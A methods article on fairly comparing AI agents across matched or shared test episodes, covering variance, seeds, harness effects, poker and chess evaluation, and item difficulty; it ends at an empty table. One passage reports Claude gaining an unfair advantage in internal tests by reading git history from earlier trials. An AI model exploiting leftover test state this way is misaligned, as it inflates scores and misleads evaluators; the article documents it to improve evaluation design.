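# Comparing AI agents fairly on matched test episodes

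## What it means to compare agents on matched episodes

An AI agent is a model joined to software that lets it act, for example by running code, using a website or moving a robot arm. Evaluators usually compare two agents by giving both the same tasks and averaging the scores. When they cannot do that, they compare the agents on matched episodes, which means giving each agent its own set of tasks and choosing the sets to be equally hard by some measure.

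Suppose agent A solves 62% of one set of tasks and agent B solves 57% of another. A looks better. But suppose also that the tasks come in an easy and a hard kind, in these proportions:

| Agent | Solves, of easy tasks | Solves, of hard tasks | Easy tasks in its set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% | 60% | 62% |
| B | 84% | 39% | 40% | 57% |

B scores four points higher than A on both the easy and the hard tasks. A leads overall only because it was tested on an easier set, on which B would have scored 66%.

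The figures are invented, but robotics researchers know the problem well. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) describes two robot policies (programs that turn camera images into movements) with overall success rates of 72% and 80%. Success depended heavily on the starting position. If one policy had happened to start mostly from positions 1 and 2 and the other mostly from 3 and 4, the researchers might have concluded that one was much better.

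Luck can also produce the gap between 62% and 57%, even when the tasks don't differ. With 100 tasks per agent, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about ±14 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran six coding agents three times each on the same model. In four of six such comparisons, the gap between the best and worst agents' averages was about as large as the gap between two runs of a single agent.

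An evaluator can call agent A better only if the gap between the two agents' scores is larger than chance would produce and neither agent received an easier set of episodes. More runs reduce the effect of chance but don't correct for a difference in difficulty between the sets.

### Agents, episodes and scores

The software around the model is its harness, which supplies tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the model and harness together. A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that also preserved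 its hidden reasoning between requests. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect when testing coding agents on simulated robots, where changing the harness could move a model's success rate by up to 12 percentage points. "A" and "B" therefore each mean one model in one harness, and the same model in a new harness counts as a different agent.

An episode is one run of an agent on one task or starting situation. It ends with a score, which may be pass or fail or may give partial credit. In a simulator, the evaluator can recreate a situation by reusing its seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random draws. The seed does not normally fix the agent's own randomness, and Anthropic points out that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next.

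An episode's score also has to reflect what the agent did in that episode. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated user mentioned a fact in one episode, told the agent not to act on it yet, and asked for the action, a refund, in a later episode. Some agents processed the refund immediately, so the later episode counted as a success even though the agent had done nothing in it. The designers changed the rule so that an episode succeeds only if the required condition changes from false to true during that episode.

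### The target quantity

Let e stand for everything the evaluator fixes before a run: the task, the starting situation and the seed, if there is one. Let Y(A,e) be agent A's score on e. The quantity that the comparison aims at is

Δ = the mean of Y(A,e) − Y(B,e) over a stated population of episodes e,

where the mean also averages over whatever randomness the agents bring themselves. The definition refers to both agents' scores on the same e, even if the evaluator will only ever observe one of them.

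The result of a comparison also depends on which population the evaluator states. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a publication on evaluation statistics from the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in a fixed benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions). Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. When each agent has its own episodes, the two sets have to represent either a common pool or a wider population, and the evaluator has to say which.

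What the evaluator observes is something else. Write m(A,S₁) for A's expected average score on its set S₁, and m(B,S₂) for B's on S₂. Then

m(A,S₁) − m(B,S₂) = [m(A,S₁) − m(B,S₁)] + [m(B,S₁) − m(B,S₂)].

In the opening example, this gives 62 − 57 = (62 − 66) + (66 − 57), or 5 = −4 + 9. The −4 is the difference between the agents on the same tasks. The 9 is how much easier S₁ is for B, which can't be calculated from the data because B never ran on S₁.

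### Why agents end up with different episodes

In a paired comparison, both agents run the same episodes and the evaluator analyses the difference between their scores on each one. This removes the unwanted term and usually reduces the chance error too. Pairing is therefore the better default, though there are several reasons to depart from it.

Public test problems can end up in an agent's training data, which is known as contamination. If one agent has trained on GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, and another has not, giving both the same GSM8k problems holds the tasks constant but still favours the first. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' accuracy on GSM8k with their accuracy on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind that people wrote without help from any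 language model. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. If both agents are still available, the evaluator can run them on the new set to get a paired comparison. This isn't possible when one agent has a score only on the old set and can no longer be run.

Information left over from earlier episodes can change an agent's score on later ones. In internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the git history (the log of code changes) from earlier trials. Starting each trial in a clean environment prevents this, but is unsuitable when memory is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026), for example, has agents answer a sequence of questions about one environment while keeping the maps and other records they have built up. Once such an agent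 has seen a question, it can't be tested on that question as if it were new, so a repeat measurement needs different questions. Keeping memory between episodes can also lower scores. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot policy trained with its memory reset before each episode fell from 50.0% to 36.8% mean success when the memory carried over.

A physical trial cannot be repeated exactly. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* reports that after the researchers reorganised their lab, one of their policies failed all eight new trials from the same starting positions. *Mulligan* (2026) reports that the policy had earlier succeeded in 13 out of 20. The results evidently depended on features of the room that nobody had recorded. Sometimes experimenters cannot reliably reproduce even the visible layout, which is why the robot tests in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*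 (2026) left out five blocks of trials. *RoboArena* (2025) calls reproducing standard conditions in the real world "extremely challenging", especially across institutions, and instead compares pairs of policies across many different scenes.

Tests also become less useful over time, and their maintainers replace them. The first ARC-AGI competitions used the same 100 private tasks from 2020 to 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores on those tasks, each of which gave away a little information about how to do well on them. An old agent's score on the original test can't be compared directly with a new agent's score on its replacement, ARC-AGI-2, which is harder by design. OpenAI's o3 model at its medium setting scored 53% on the old test and 3% on the new one. Within ARC-AGI-2, though, the designers tried to make the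 public, semi-private and private evaluation sets comparable, so that a score on one would predict a score on another.

### Matched sets and the equivalence assumption

Matched sets are two sets of different episodes chosen so that a matching statistic, a number measured for each task, has the same mean or the same distribution in both. Chollet and colleagues used the proportion of human participants who solved a task completely, and they grouped the tasks so that the mean of this proportion differed by no more than one percentage point between the sets. Zhang and colleagues used the number of steps in each problem's solution and the size of its answer.

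The comparison then depends on the equivalence assumption, which is that each agent would have the same expected score on either matched set. Matching on a statistic s makes this assumption true if two conditions hold.

1. Given s, each agent's expected score is the same in both sets. Among tasks that, say, 70% of people solve, A does as well on those in S₁ as on those in S₂, and so does B. This has to be true at every value of s that occurs.
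2. The statistic s has the same distribution in both sets.

An agent's expected score on a set is the average of its expected scores at each value of s, weighted by how often that value occurs. The first condition makes the scores equal and the second makes the weights equal, so the averages are equal.

If only B satisfies the assumption, the observed gap is still a fair estimate of the difference between the agents on S₁; if only A does, it is a fair estimate for S₂. If both do, it doesn't matter which agent received which set. The gap estimates Δ only if the sets also represent the stated population, since two equivalent sets can both be much harder than the episodes in that population.

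The first condition is the hard one to meet, because it covers everything about the tasks that s leaves out. In the 2020 ARC competition, the entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force program search. Two tasks may be equally easy for people even though this kind of search can solve only one of them. If one set has more tasks that search can solve, a search-based agent will do better on it, even if the human solve rates are the same.

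Three weaker facts often stand in for equivalence, and none of them implies it.

Matching the means of s is easiest, but it does not meet even the second condition, because two sets with the same mean can have different spreads.

If a reference agent (one outside the comparison, used to check the sets) scores equally on both sets, they are equally hard for that agent. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models too old to have trained on GSM8k, and found minimal differences between their scores on GSM8k and on the new problems. This is useful evidence against a large mismatch in difficulty. But a newer agent may solve problems differently, so the sets may not be equally hard for it. A very weak reference agent will also fail nearly everything in both sets, however much they differ in difficulty.

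Equal appearance is the weakest evidence that episodes are equally hard for agents. Zhang and colleagues also showed people five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and paid them for finding the odd one out. People found it in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, where guessing gives 20%. The new problems therefore look like the old ones to people, but they may not be equally hard for a given model. The researchers ask readers to treat the two sets as highly similar but "not identically distributed".

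### Random assignment as the baseline

Random assignment can provide equivalence without any measure of difficulty. All the episodes go into one pool, and a random draw decides which go to A and which to B. The draw doesn't depend on any property of the tasks, recorded or not. Over many possible draws, each agent's average score therefore centres on what that agent would score on the whole pool, and the difference between the averages centres on Δ for that pool. No matching statistic offers this protection against unmeasured properties.

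A trial of AI tools for programmers illustrates the design, although it compares two working conditions rather than two agents. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) collected 246 real tasks from 16 developers. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. For all but 25 early tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Because the forecasts were made before the coin flip, the researchers could use them as a measure of task difficulty to reduce noise in the estimate.

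In the follow-up trial, METR (2026), the research organisation behind both trials, found that 30% to 50% of developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Random assignment balances the tasks that are submitted, but these no longer represented the developers' ordinary work. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Missing scores like these undo the balance that random assignment created. The same would happen if an evaluator randomised episodes properly and then dropped the ones on which an agent crashed.

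Even when nothing goes missing, random assignment makes the agents' task sets equivalent only on average, and an evaluator makes only one assignment. If 40 tasks, half easy and half hard, are split at random so that each agent gets 20, then about a third of the time one agent gets at least 12 easy tasks and the other at most 8. That is at least as uneven as the 60–40 split in the opening example. At the success rates given there, random assignment shifts the gap between the agents with a standard deviation of about 7 points. With 200 tasks each, the standard deviation is about 2 points.

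Matching removes this part of the luck. If every agent gets exactly ten easy and ten hard tasks, no agent can benefit from an easier mix. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that in robot trials, independent draws can give policies unequal mixes of starting conditions, while sampling without replacement can ensure that every policy is tested on each type equally often. Matching helps most when the matched statistic predicts scores well, and the benefit fades as the sets grow.

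Matching and random assignment can be combined. If the evaluator matches tasks on s and then randomly assigns the matched tasks to the agents, matching balances what s measures and random assignment balances everything else on average. This requires a single pool in which any task could have gone to either agent. A retired test and its replacement do not form such a pool, because the old agent's episodes were settled before the new tasks existed. Any difference between the two sets of tasks that s does not capture then becomes part of the difference between the scores.

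## Giving every agent the same episodes

If both agents are still available and neither has seen the tasks before, the evaluator should give them the same episodes. The more closely their scores rise and fall together across episodes, the more this improves the precision of the comparison.

### The variance of a paired difference

Suppose both agents run the same n episodes, drawn at random from the stated population. On episode eᵢ the difference between them is Dᵢ = Y(A,eᵢ) − Y(B,eᵢ), and the average of these differences estimates Δ. Let σA and σB be the standard deviations of the agents' scores across episodes, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores on the same episode. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσAσB. Averaging over n independent episodes divides the result by n:

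variance of the paired estimate = (σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB)/n.

If the agents run unrelated episodes instead, the covariance is zero and the last term disappears.

Suppose two agents each pass about half of 100 pass-or-fail tasks, so that each agent's score on a task has a variance of 0.25, and the correlation ρ between their scores on the same task is 0.6. If both agents run the same tasks, the variance of the difference between their mean scores is (0.25 + 0.25 − 0.30)/100 = 0.002, which gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. If each agent runs an independent set of tasks, the variance is 0.005 and the standard error is 7.1 points. Matching the precision of 100 shared tasks would then require 250 tasks per agent. When the two agents' scores have equal variance, the ratio of independent to shared tasks needed for the same precision is always 1/(1 − ρ).

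With these numbers, the agents get the same result on about 80 of the 100 tasks. The difference in their scores comes entirely from the other 20, which only one agent passes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends McNemar's test for paired pass-or-fail outcomes, and this test uses only those 20 tasks. Suppose A alone passes 15 of them and B alone passes 5, so that A leads by ten points. If neither agent were better, each of the 20 tasks would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15–5 would occur about 4% of the time. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would put the chance of a gap of ten points or more at about 16%.

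Some measures are not averages over tasks. The F-score, for example, is a nonlinear function of error counts from the whole test. For these measures, Jarmak recommends resampling the tasks with each pair of results kept together and recomputing the whole measure each time. Any paired analysis needs both agents' scores on every task, because the covariance can't be calculated from two published averages, even if both agents ran the same tasks.

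Pairing does not remove the agents' own randomness. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks and found one ahead by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. It led by 0.300 on one task, enough to account for the whole gap. She then ran each configuration three times, and the lead fell to 0.0035, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0005 to 0.0074. On the task that had produced the gap, both configurations scored 0.800 every time, so one unusually low run had decided the original comparison even though it was paired.

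Repeating runs helps more when the agents share episodes. In the example with 100 tasks, suppose both agents have the same chance of passing any given task, though this chance varies between tasks. Averaging four runs per task would reduce the paired standard error from 4.5 points to 2.2. With independent episodes, the standard error would only fall from 7.1 points to 5.9, because most of it comes from which tasks each agent happened to receive.

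### How much precision matched episodes keep

Now suppose that A and B run different tasks, e and e′, which the evaluator has matched one to one on a statistic s. Let μA(s) be A's average score on tasks with a given value of s, and μB(s) the same for B. If the evaluator draws e and e′ separately from the tasks with that value, then s is the only thing connecting the two scores. Their covariance is

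Cov(μA(s), μB(s)).

When both agents run the same task, the covariance has a second part:

Cov(μA(s), μB(s)) + the average covariance of their scores among tasks with the same s.

Matching removes this second part. If a task contains an error message that would mislead either agent, giving both agents that task lowers both scores, and the effect largely cancels out of the difference. If the agents get different tasks, the message may lower only one agent's score.

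To see the size of the loss, suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard, and each agent passes 70% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. The scores still have a variance of 0.25. Each agent's average score is 20 points above 50% on the easy tasks and 20 points below it on the hard ones, so the covariance due to s is 0.2² = 0.04, and the correlation is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16.

| Episodes the agents receive | Correlation between paired scores | Standard error with 100 tasks each | Tasks each for a standard error of 4.5 points |
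|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.60 | 4.5 points | 100 |
| Different, matched as easy or hard | 0.16 | 6.5 points | 210 |
| Different, unmatched | 0 | 7.1 points | 250 |

Matching on a rough measure of difficulty therefore recovers only a small part of the benefit of sharing the episodes. A statistic that predicted both agents' scores better would recover more. The calculation also relies on the matched sets satisfying the equivalence assumption, which is unnecessary when the agents share episodes.

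### Shared seeds in an economic simulation

In a simulator, two runs can share random events as well as a task. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of sharing them in a simulated economy of 100 households. A government learned by trial and error how to set taxes, with or without the option of paying everyone a basic income. The study compared two policy regimes, but the statistics are the same as for two agents. Each seed fixed the initial conditions, the economic shocks and the randomness in learning.

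Sharma ran both regimes with the same 22 seeds under each of three government objectives: raising output, reducing inequality, or both. Across seeds, the correlation between the two regimes' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for output per person and wealth inequality. The table gives the effects of adding a basic income when the government pursued both objectives. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one household has everything.

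| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval, paired | 95% interval, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
| Income Gini | −0.022 | −0.044 to −0.000 | −0.077 to 0.033 |
| Output per person (×10⁵) | −0.942 | −3.142 to 1.257 | −23.051 to 21.165 |
| Taxes as a share of output | 0.045 | 0.008 to 0.081 | −0.058 to 0.147 |

Both sets of intervals come from the same 44 runs, so the estimated effects are identical. The fall in wealth inequality is clear only when the analysis uses the pairing. Its independent interval is 4.6 times as wide as the paired one, and narrowing it to match would take about 20 times as many runs. For output, the paired interval is a tenth as wide as the independent one but still includes zero.

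Sharma suggests that the correlations are high because the learning process seems to settle into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. Adding a basic income would then change the details of that regime without moving the government to another. Output under the combined objective supports this, since the typical difference between two runs with the same seed was about 6% of the variation between seeds. For wealth inequality, the corresponding figure was 50% to 70%.

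This result comes from one simulator and one kind of intervention, and other comparisons may gain much less. If the seed controls only a small part of what varies, ρ will be low. If one agent tends to do well where the other does badly, ρ is negative and pairing increases the variance. In the 100-task example, a correlation of −0.3 would raise the standard error to 8.1 points, though the paired estimate would still be unbiased.

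Reusing a seed also doesn't guarantee that both agents face the same random events. Many simulators take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If A makes one extra move that uses a random number, every later random event in its episode may differ from B's. Simulator designers can prevent this by giving each source of randomness its own sequence, so the weather on day 10, for example, doesn't depend on how many moves the agent has made. An opponent that reacts to the agent can still make the two episodes diverge.

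### When a shared label covers different episodes

Two results can be meaningfully paired only if they share more than a label. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising an AI agent that designs aircraft wings and tests them in a fluid simulation. Each type of agent ran ten episodes on each of the same three tasks, numbered by the same ten seeds. The researchers did not pair the episodes because, for these agents, "a seed is a label". The seed did not control the language model's random choices, so episodes with the same number had only the task in common. The researchers did compare the benchmark's conventional optimisation programs seed by seed.

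Pairing the agents' episodes by number would have gained nothing, since the expected correlation is zero, and it could have been misleading. Ten unrelated pairs often have a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction by chance, so an evaluator who tried both paired and independent analyses could report whichever gave the narrower interval. For this reason, Jarmak warns against choosing the pairs after seeing the results. Yang and colleagues treated the episodes as independent and found one clear difference in design quality after four simulations. For wings carrying a medium load, the agent that planned its own research achieved a lift-to-drag ratio 1.77 higher than one that had to draw up and compare explicit plans, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 3.21.

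Tasks with the same name may also start from different states. When Jarmak had one of her own experiments reviewed, she learned that one agent would receive a code repository in its original form while the other would receive a transformed version. She judged the pairing invalid, even though the task labels matched, because the agents wouldn't be working on the same code. She says the software the code depends on, the agents' permissions, the time limit and the scoring rules also have to match.

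Conditions can change during a test. In the wing experiments, the grading service failed on ten requests before starting the simulation, nine of them within twelve minutes. One agent submitted the same wing five times during the failure, using up five of its 32 tests. Yang and colleagues later regraded the five affected wings, and three received valid scores. An agent working on the same task an hour later would have had an easier episode. An evaluator can limit this risk by alternating the agents' runs instead of finishing one agent before starting the next.

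Testing the same item twice shows how consistently an environment produces the same result. The wing benchmark simulated 809 combinations of task and wing more than once. In 800 of them, the repeats agreed on whether the wing received a valid score. The other nine all involved time limits or software errors, which can depend on the machine as well as the wing.

Scores reported under the same model name can also come from different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which also preserved the model's hidden reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

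Many news reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW, which had published this comparison itself, pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, a lead of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the reported gap came from giving Astra a different harness. The reports presented a comparison of two agents on the same games as a comparison of two models.

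It is not obvious which harness is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. In OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old context, Sol scored 38.3%. That score may not be directly comparable with the 7.8% figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain, but 38.3 is almost five times 7.8, so something other than the settings probably differed too.

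François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. The Decoder reports that, in his response to OpenAI's results, he acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. Using one harness for every model holds the software constant, though it may handicap a model designed to work differently. If each company chooses its own harness, the comparison is between complete agents, and readers can't tell from the scores how much of a gap is due to the models.

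### Replaying the cards and subtracting the luck

Poker researchers have had to deal with an unusual amount of chance. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance.

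Duplicate poker reduces luck by replaying the same cards with the seats swapped. Suppose player A is dealt a pair of aces and wins 20 chips from player B. In the replay, B gets the aces and wins 14 chips from A. A is 6 chips ahead over the two hands, and the aces have helped each side once. A program has to start the replay with no memory of the first hand. People can't forget the cards, so a human team needs two players, who play opposite sides of the deal at separate tables.

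Alternating seats without replaying the cards balances any advantage of position but leaves the luck of the deal. Duplicate poker removes that luck by replaying the same cards with the seats swapped, but the players' own decisions still introduce some chance. Good players vary their decisions at random so that opponents can't predict them, and a different bet in the replay can lead to a very different result.

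AIVAT, short for "action-informed value assessment tool", removes luck by calculation, without a replay. It starts from an estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. After every random event, it adds a correction to the player's result, equal to the average estimated value before the event minus the estimated value after it. Suppose a good card and a bad card are equally likely, and the estimates are +10 chips after the good card and −6 after the bad one, for an average of +2. If the good card comes, the correction is 2 − 10 = −8, so a player who won 12 chips gets a corrected result of 4. If the bad card comes, the correction is 2 − (−6) = +8, so a player who lost 5 chips gets 3. The two results still average 3.5, but they are now 1 chip apart instead of 17.

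The correction averages zero even if the estimates are poor, as long as they are fixed in advance and the probabilities are right. Bad estimates therefore make the result less precise but don't favour either player. A player also can't raise its expected score by adapting its play to the correction.

Burch and colleagues extend the idea in two ways. If they know the probability of each action a program might choose, they treat its choices as random events and correct for them too. They also average over all the private hands the program could have held, weighting each by how likely it was given the program's play. This is possible because the opponent couldn't see the hand and would have acted the same way whatever it was.

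In a test on a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em between copies of the same program, the method reduced the standard deviation of the result per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1. With that reduction, about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation by only 18%. The value estimates came from a much simplified game that lumped most card situations together, so the method did not depend on accurate estimates. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) recounts that later uses included evaluations of the poker programs DeepStack and Pluribus.

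Because AIVAT corrects each hand separately, it also works when two agents never play the same cards. Evaluators could use its correction for random events in any simulator where they know the probabilities of those events. Correcting for an agent's own choices is harder, because evaluators would need the probability of each action, which the developer of a commercial agent may not disclose. The method also can't correct for the selection of tasks picked by hand, because the probability of picking each task is unknown.

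### Balanced pairs of chess games

Chess-engine testers give both engines the same opening moves and play each opening twice, switching colours for the second game. A contributor to the forum discussion *Repeating games with switched colors reduces Elo error* describes this as long-standing practice at Fishtest, which tests changes to the Stockfish engine, and at the engine championship TCEC. If an opening favours White, each engine benefits once. Evaluators can do the same with matched sets by having the agents swap sets, if both agents can run both sets.

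The natural unit of analysis is then the pair of games, in which an engine can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model*, a 2019 discussion, one tester reports that analysing pairs reduced the variance by 12% with an ordinary collection of openings and by 9% with especially balanced ones. The reduction should be larger when the openings strongly favour White. For example, if two equal engines play openings from which White wins half the games and draws the rest, analysing pairs halves the variance.

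Another reason testers now prefer such openings is that strong engines draw most games from level positions, and a draw gives as little information about which engine is better as a task that both agents pass. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl announced that Fishtest was adopting a set of his openings that an engine evaluates at between +0.90 and +1.19 for White, where +1 is roughly the value of an extra pawn. He expected the share of draws to fall from around 90% to around 50%.

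If an opening gives White too large an advantage, White wins both games, each engine scores one point, and the pair is as uninformative as two draws. In the test tournaments that Pohl describes in *Unbalanced Human Openings released*, openings evaluated between +0.80 and +0.89 separated the engines best. For his 2024 collection, Pohl recommends starting with openings between +0.85 and +0.94 and moving to a higher band if too many games are drawn, as long as more than 45% are still drawn.

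Choosing openings this way changes the kind of games on which the engines are compared. According to the proposal Pohl quotes, the new set would slightly favour changes to Stockfish that do well in "sharp" positions, where one mistake can decide the game. An improvement measured on these openings may differ in size in games that begin from the normal starting position.

The evaluation band is an imperfect matching statistic. One user complained to the Stockfish project, in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, that the band let in openings with too large an advantage. Someone replied that the project was already checking the positions against a separate database of chess analysis and might remove some later, but that this wasn't urgent. Switching colours makes such errors less serious, because both engines still play both sides of a badly evaluated opening. If each engine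 had its own set of openings and played each only once, the fairness of the comparison would depend on those evaluations.

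## Choosing the statistic to match on

Evaluators can match chess episodes on an engine's evaluation of the opening. For other agents, they can use statistics such as how many people solve a task, how long people take, or how often earlier agents succeeded. A good statistic meets three requirements.

The evaluator must be able to fix the statistic's value before the tested agent acts. The number of moves in an episode doesn't qualify, because it depends partly on the agent. If agent A solves hard mazes in 20 moves and agent B needs 20 moves for easy ones, matching on the number of moves would compare A's results on hard mazes with B's on easy ones.

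The statistic also has to predict the score of every agent in the comparison. If it predicts only agent A's scores, matching on it can balance the episode sets for A but leave one set much easier for agent B.

The evaluator also needs to measure the statistic precisely. If only three people attempt a task that 30% of people can solve, there is about a one-in-three chance that all three will fail and the task will look impossible. Such errors can make unequal sets look equal.

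### Measures taken from people and from the task

The human solve rate, which Chollet and colleagues used for ARC-AGI-2, is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the tested agent. However, measuring it precisely takes many people per task, and it predicts an agent's scores only if the agent struggles with the same tasks as people.

Human completion time can distinguish easier from harder tasks even when almost everyone eventually solves them. But it depends on which people the evaluator times, and it includes reading and typing, which may take an agent little time. Leaving out people who gave up also makes the hardest tasks look quicker than they are. Forecasts of completion time, like those the developers made in the trial of AI tools, take less effort to collect.

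Other measures come from the task itself. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that difficulty should reflect the complexity of the solution rather than the task, because a very complex environment can have a very simple solution. For example, you can reach the exit of many large mazes by keeping one hand on the left wall.

The C-test, an intelligence test made of letter series, follows this principle. Its designers calculated the difficulty of each series from the length and running time of the simplest program that generates it. The series a, d, g, j has a difficulty of 9, and the series c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a difficulty of 14. In preliminary experiments, people did worse on series with a higher calculated difficulty.

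Zhang and colleagues matched their arithmetic problems on the number of solution steps, which is a rougher version of the same idea. Steps are easy to count, but the count describes one written solution. A solver may know a shorter one, and five simple steps can be easier than one hard step.

Simulator settings, such as the number of obstacles or the starting position, are known exactly and in advance, but they may not predict scores. For example, doubling the number of obstacles doesn't affect the score if the new ones are out of the agent's way. The starting position would be an obvious choice for the two robot policies whose success depended heavily on where they started. Without such evidence, the evaluator should check whether the settings predicted earlier agents' scores before relying on them.

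### Pass rates and the Rasch model

The pass rates of reference agents measure difficulty for machines directly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) sorts multiple-choice questions by a simple version of this measure. The paper rates a question's difficulty for each language model by the fraction of the other models that answer it correctly, so that a model's own answer doesn't affect the rating. Because there are only four models, the fraction can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The correlation of correct answers across questions was 0.40 to 0.52 between pairs of models, so one model's results are a useful but rough guide to another's.

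A pass rate also depends on which agents attempted the task. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, an agent with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

Ability and difficulty share one scale, and an agent has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose that strong agents with θ = 2 solve one task half the time, and weak agents with θ = 0 solve another task half the time. Both tasks have a pass rate of 50%, but their difficulties are 2 and 0. For a new agent with θ = 1, the chance of success is

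- 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 2))) = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 27% on the task of difficulty 2, and
- 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − 0))) = 1/(1 + 1/e) ≈ 73% on the task of difficulty 0.

Two sets made of such tasks would match on pass rate and differ by 46 points for this agent.

Something similar can happen when a benchmark grows. In the textbook *AI Measurement Science* (2025), Truong and Koyejo describe LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Older models ran on the first 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones ran on all 1,055. Only the newer and generally stronger models have attempted the latest problems, so the raw pass rates on those problems make them look easier than they are.

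Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prefer fitted difficulty to failure rates more generally in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, arguing that the measure should account for the capability of the models that solve or fail a task. But the Rasch model makes little difference if every reference agent ran every task equally often. Its difficulty estimate then depends only on how many runs succeeded, not on which agents succeeded, so it puts the tasks in the same order as their pass rates.

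A common extension adds a second number, a, for how sharply a task separates strong agents from weak ones, and replaces θ − b with a(θ − b). If two tasks both have b = 0, but the first has a = 0.5 and the second has a = 2, an agent with θ = 1 solves the first 62% of the time and the second 88% of the time. An evaluator who uses this model therefore has to match the sets on a as well as b.

An advantage of fitted difficulty is that when new tasks replace old ones, they can be put on the old scale without refitting everything. Sun and colleagues keep the reference models' abilities fixed, run those models on the new task several times, and find the value of b that best fits the results. The evaluator must still be able to run the reference agents, and the method assumes that their abilities on the old tasks carry over to the new ones. If a reference agent has trained on the old tasks, its θ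 will be too high and the new tasks will look harder than they are.

In any of these models, θ describes the agent as a whole. Truong and Koyejo point out that the fitted ability of an AI model tested in a harness partly reflects the harness.

### Why equal means are not enough

Suppose set X contains only tasks that 50% of people solve. Half of the tasks in set Y are ones that 10% of people solve, and the other half are ones that 90% solve. The average human solve rate is 50% in both sets. Agent A solves every task that at least 40% of people solve and no others. Agent B solves 60% of tasks regardless of the human solve rate.

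| | Set X | Set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average human solve rate | 50% | 50% |
| Agent A | 100% | 50% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% |

Agent A leads by 40 points on set X and trails by 10 on set Y. If the evaluator gives each agent one set, the winner depends on which set agent A receives.

Equal means would be enough if each agent's success rate rose linearly with the human rate, because the average of a linear function depends only on the average of its input. Real agents don't behave this way. In *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors gave language models 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word, and collected three human answers to each puzzle. The table shows how often three of the models solved puzzles that were solved by none, one, two or all three of the people.

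| Model | None | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
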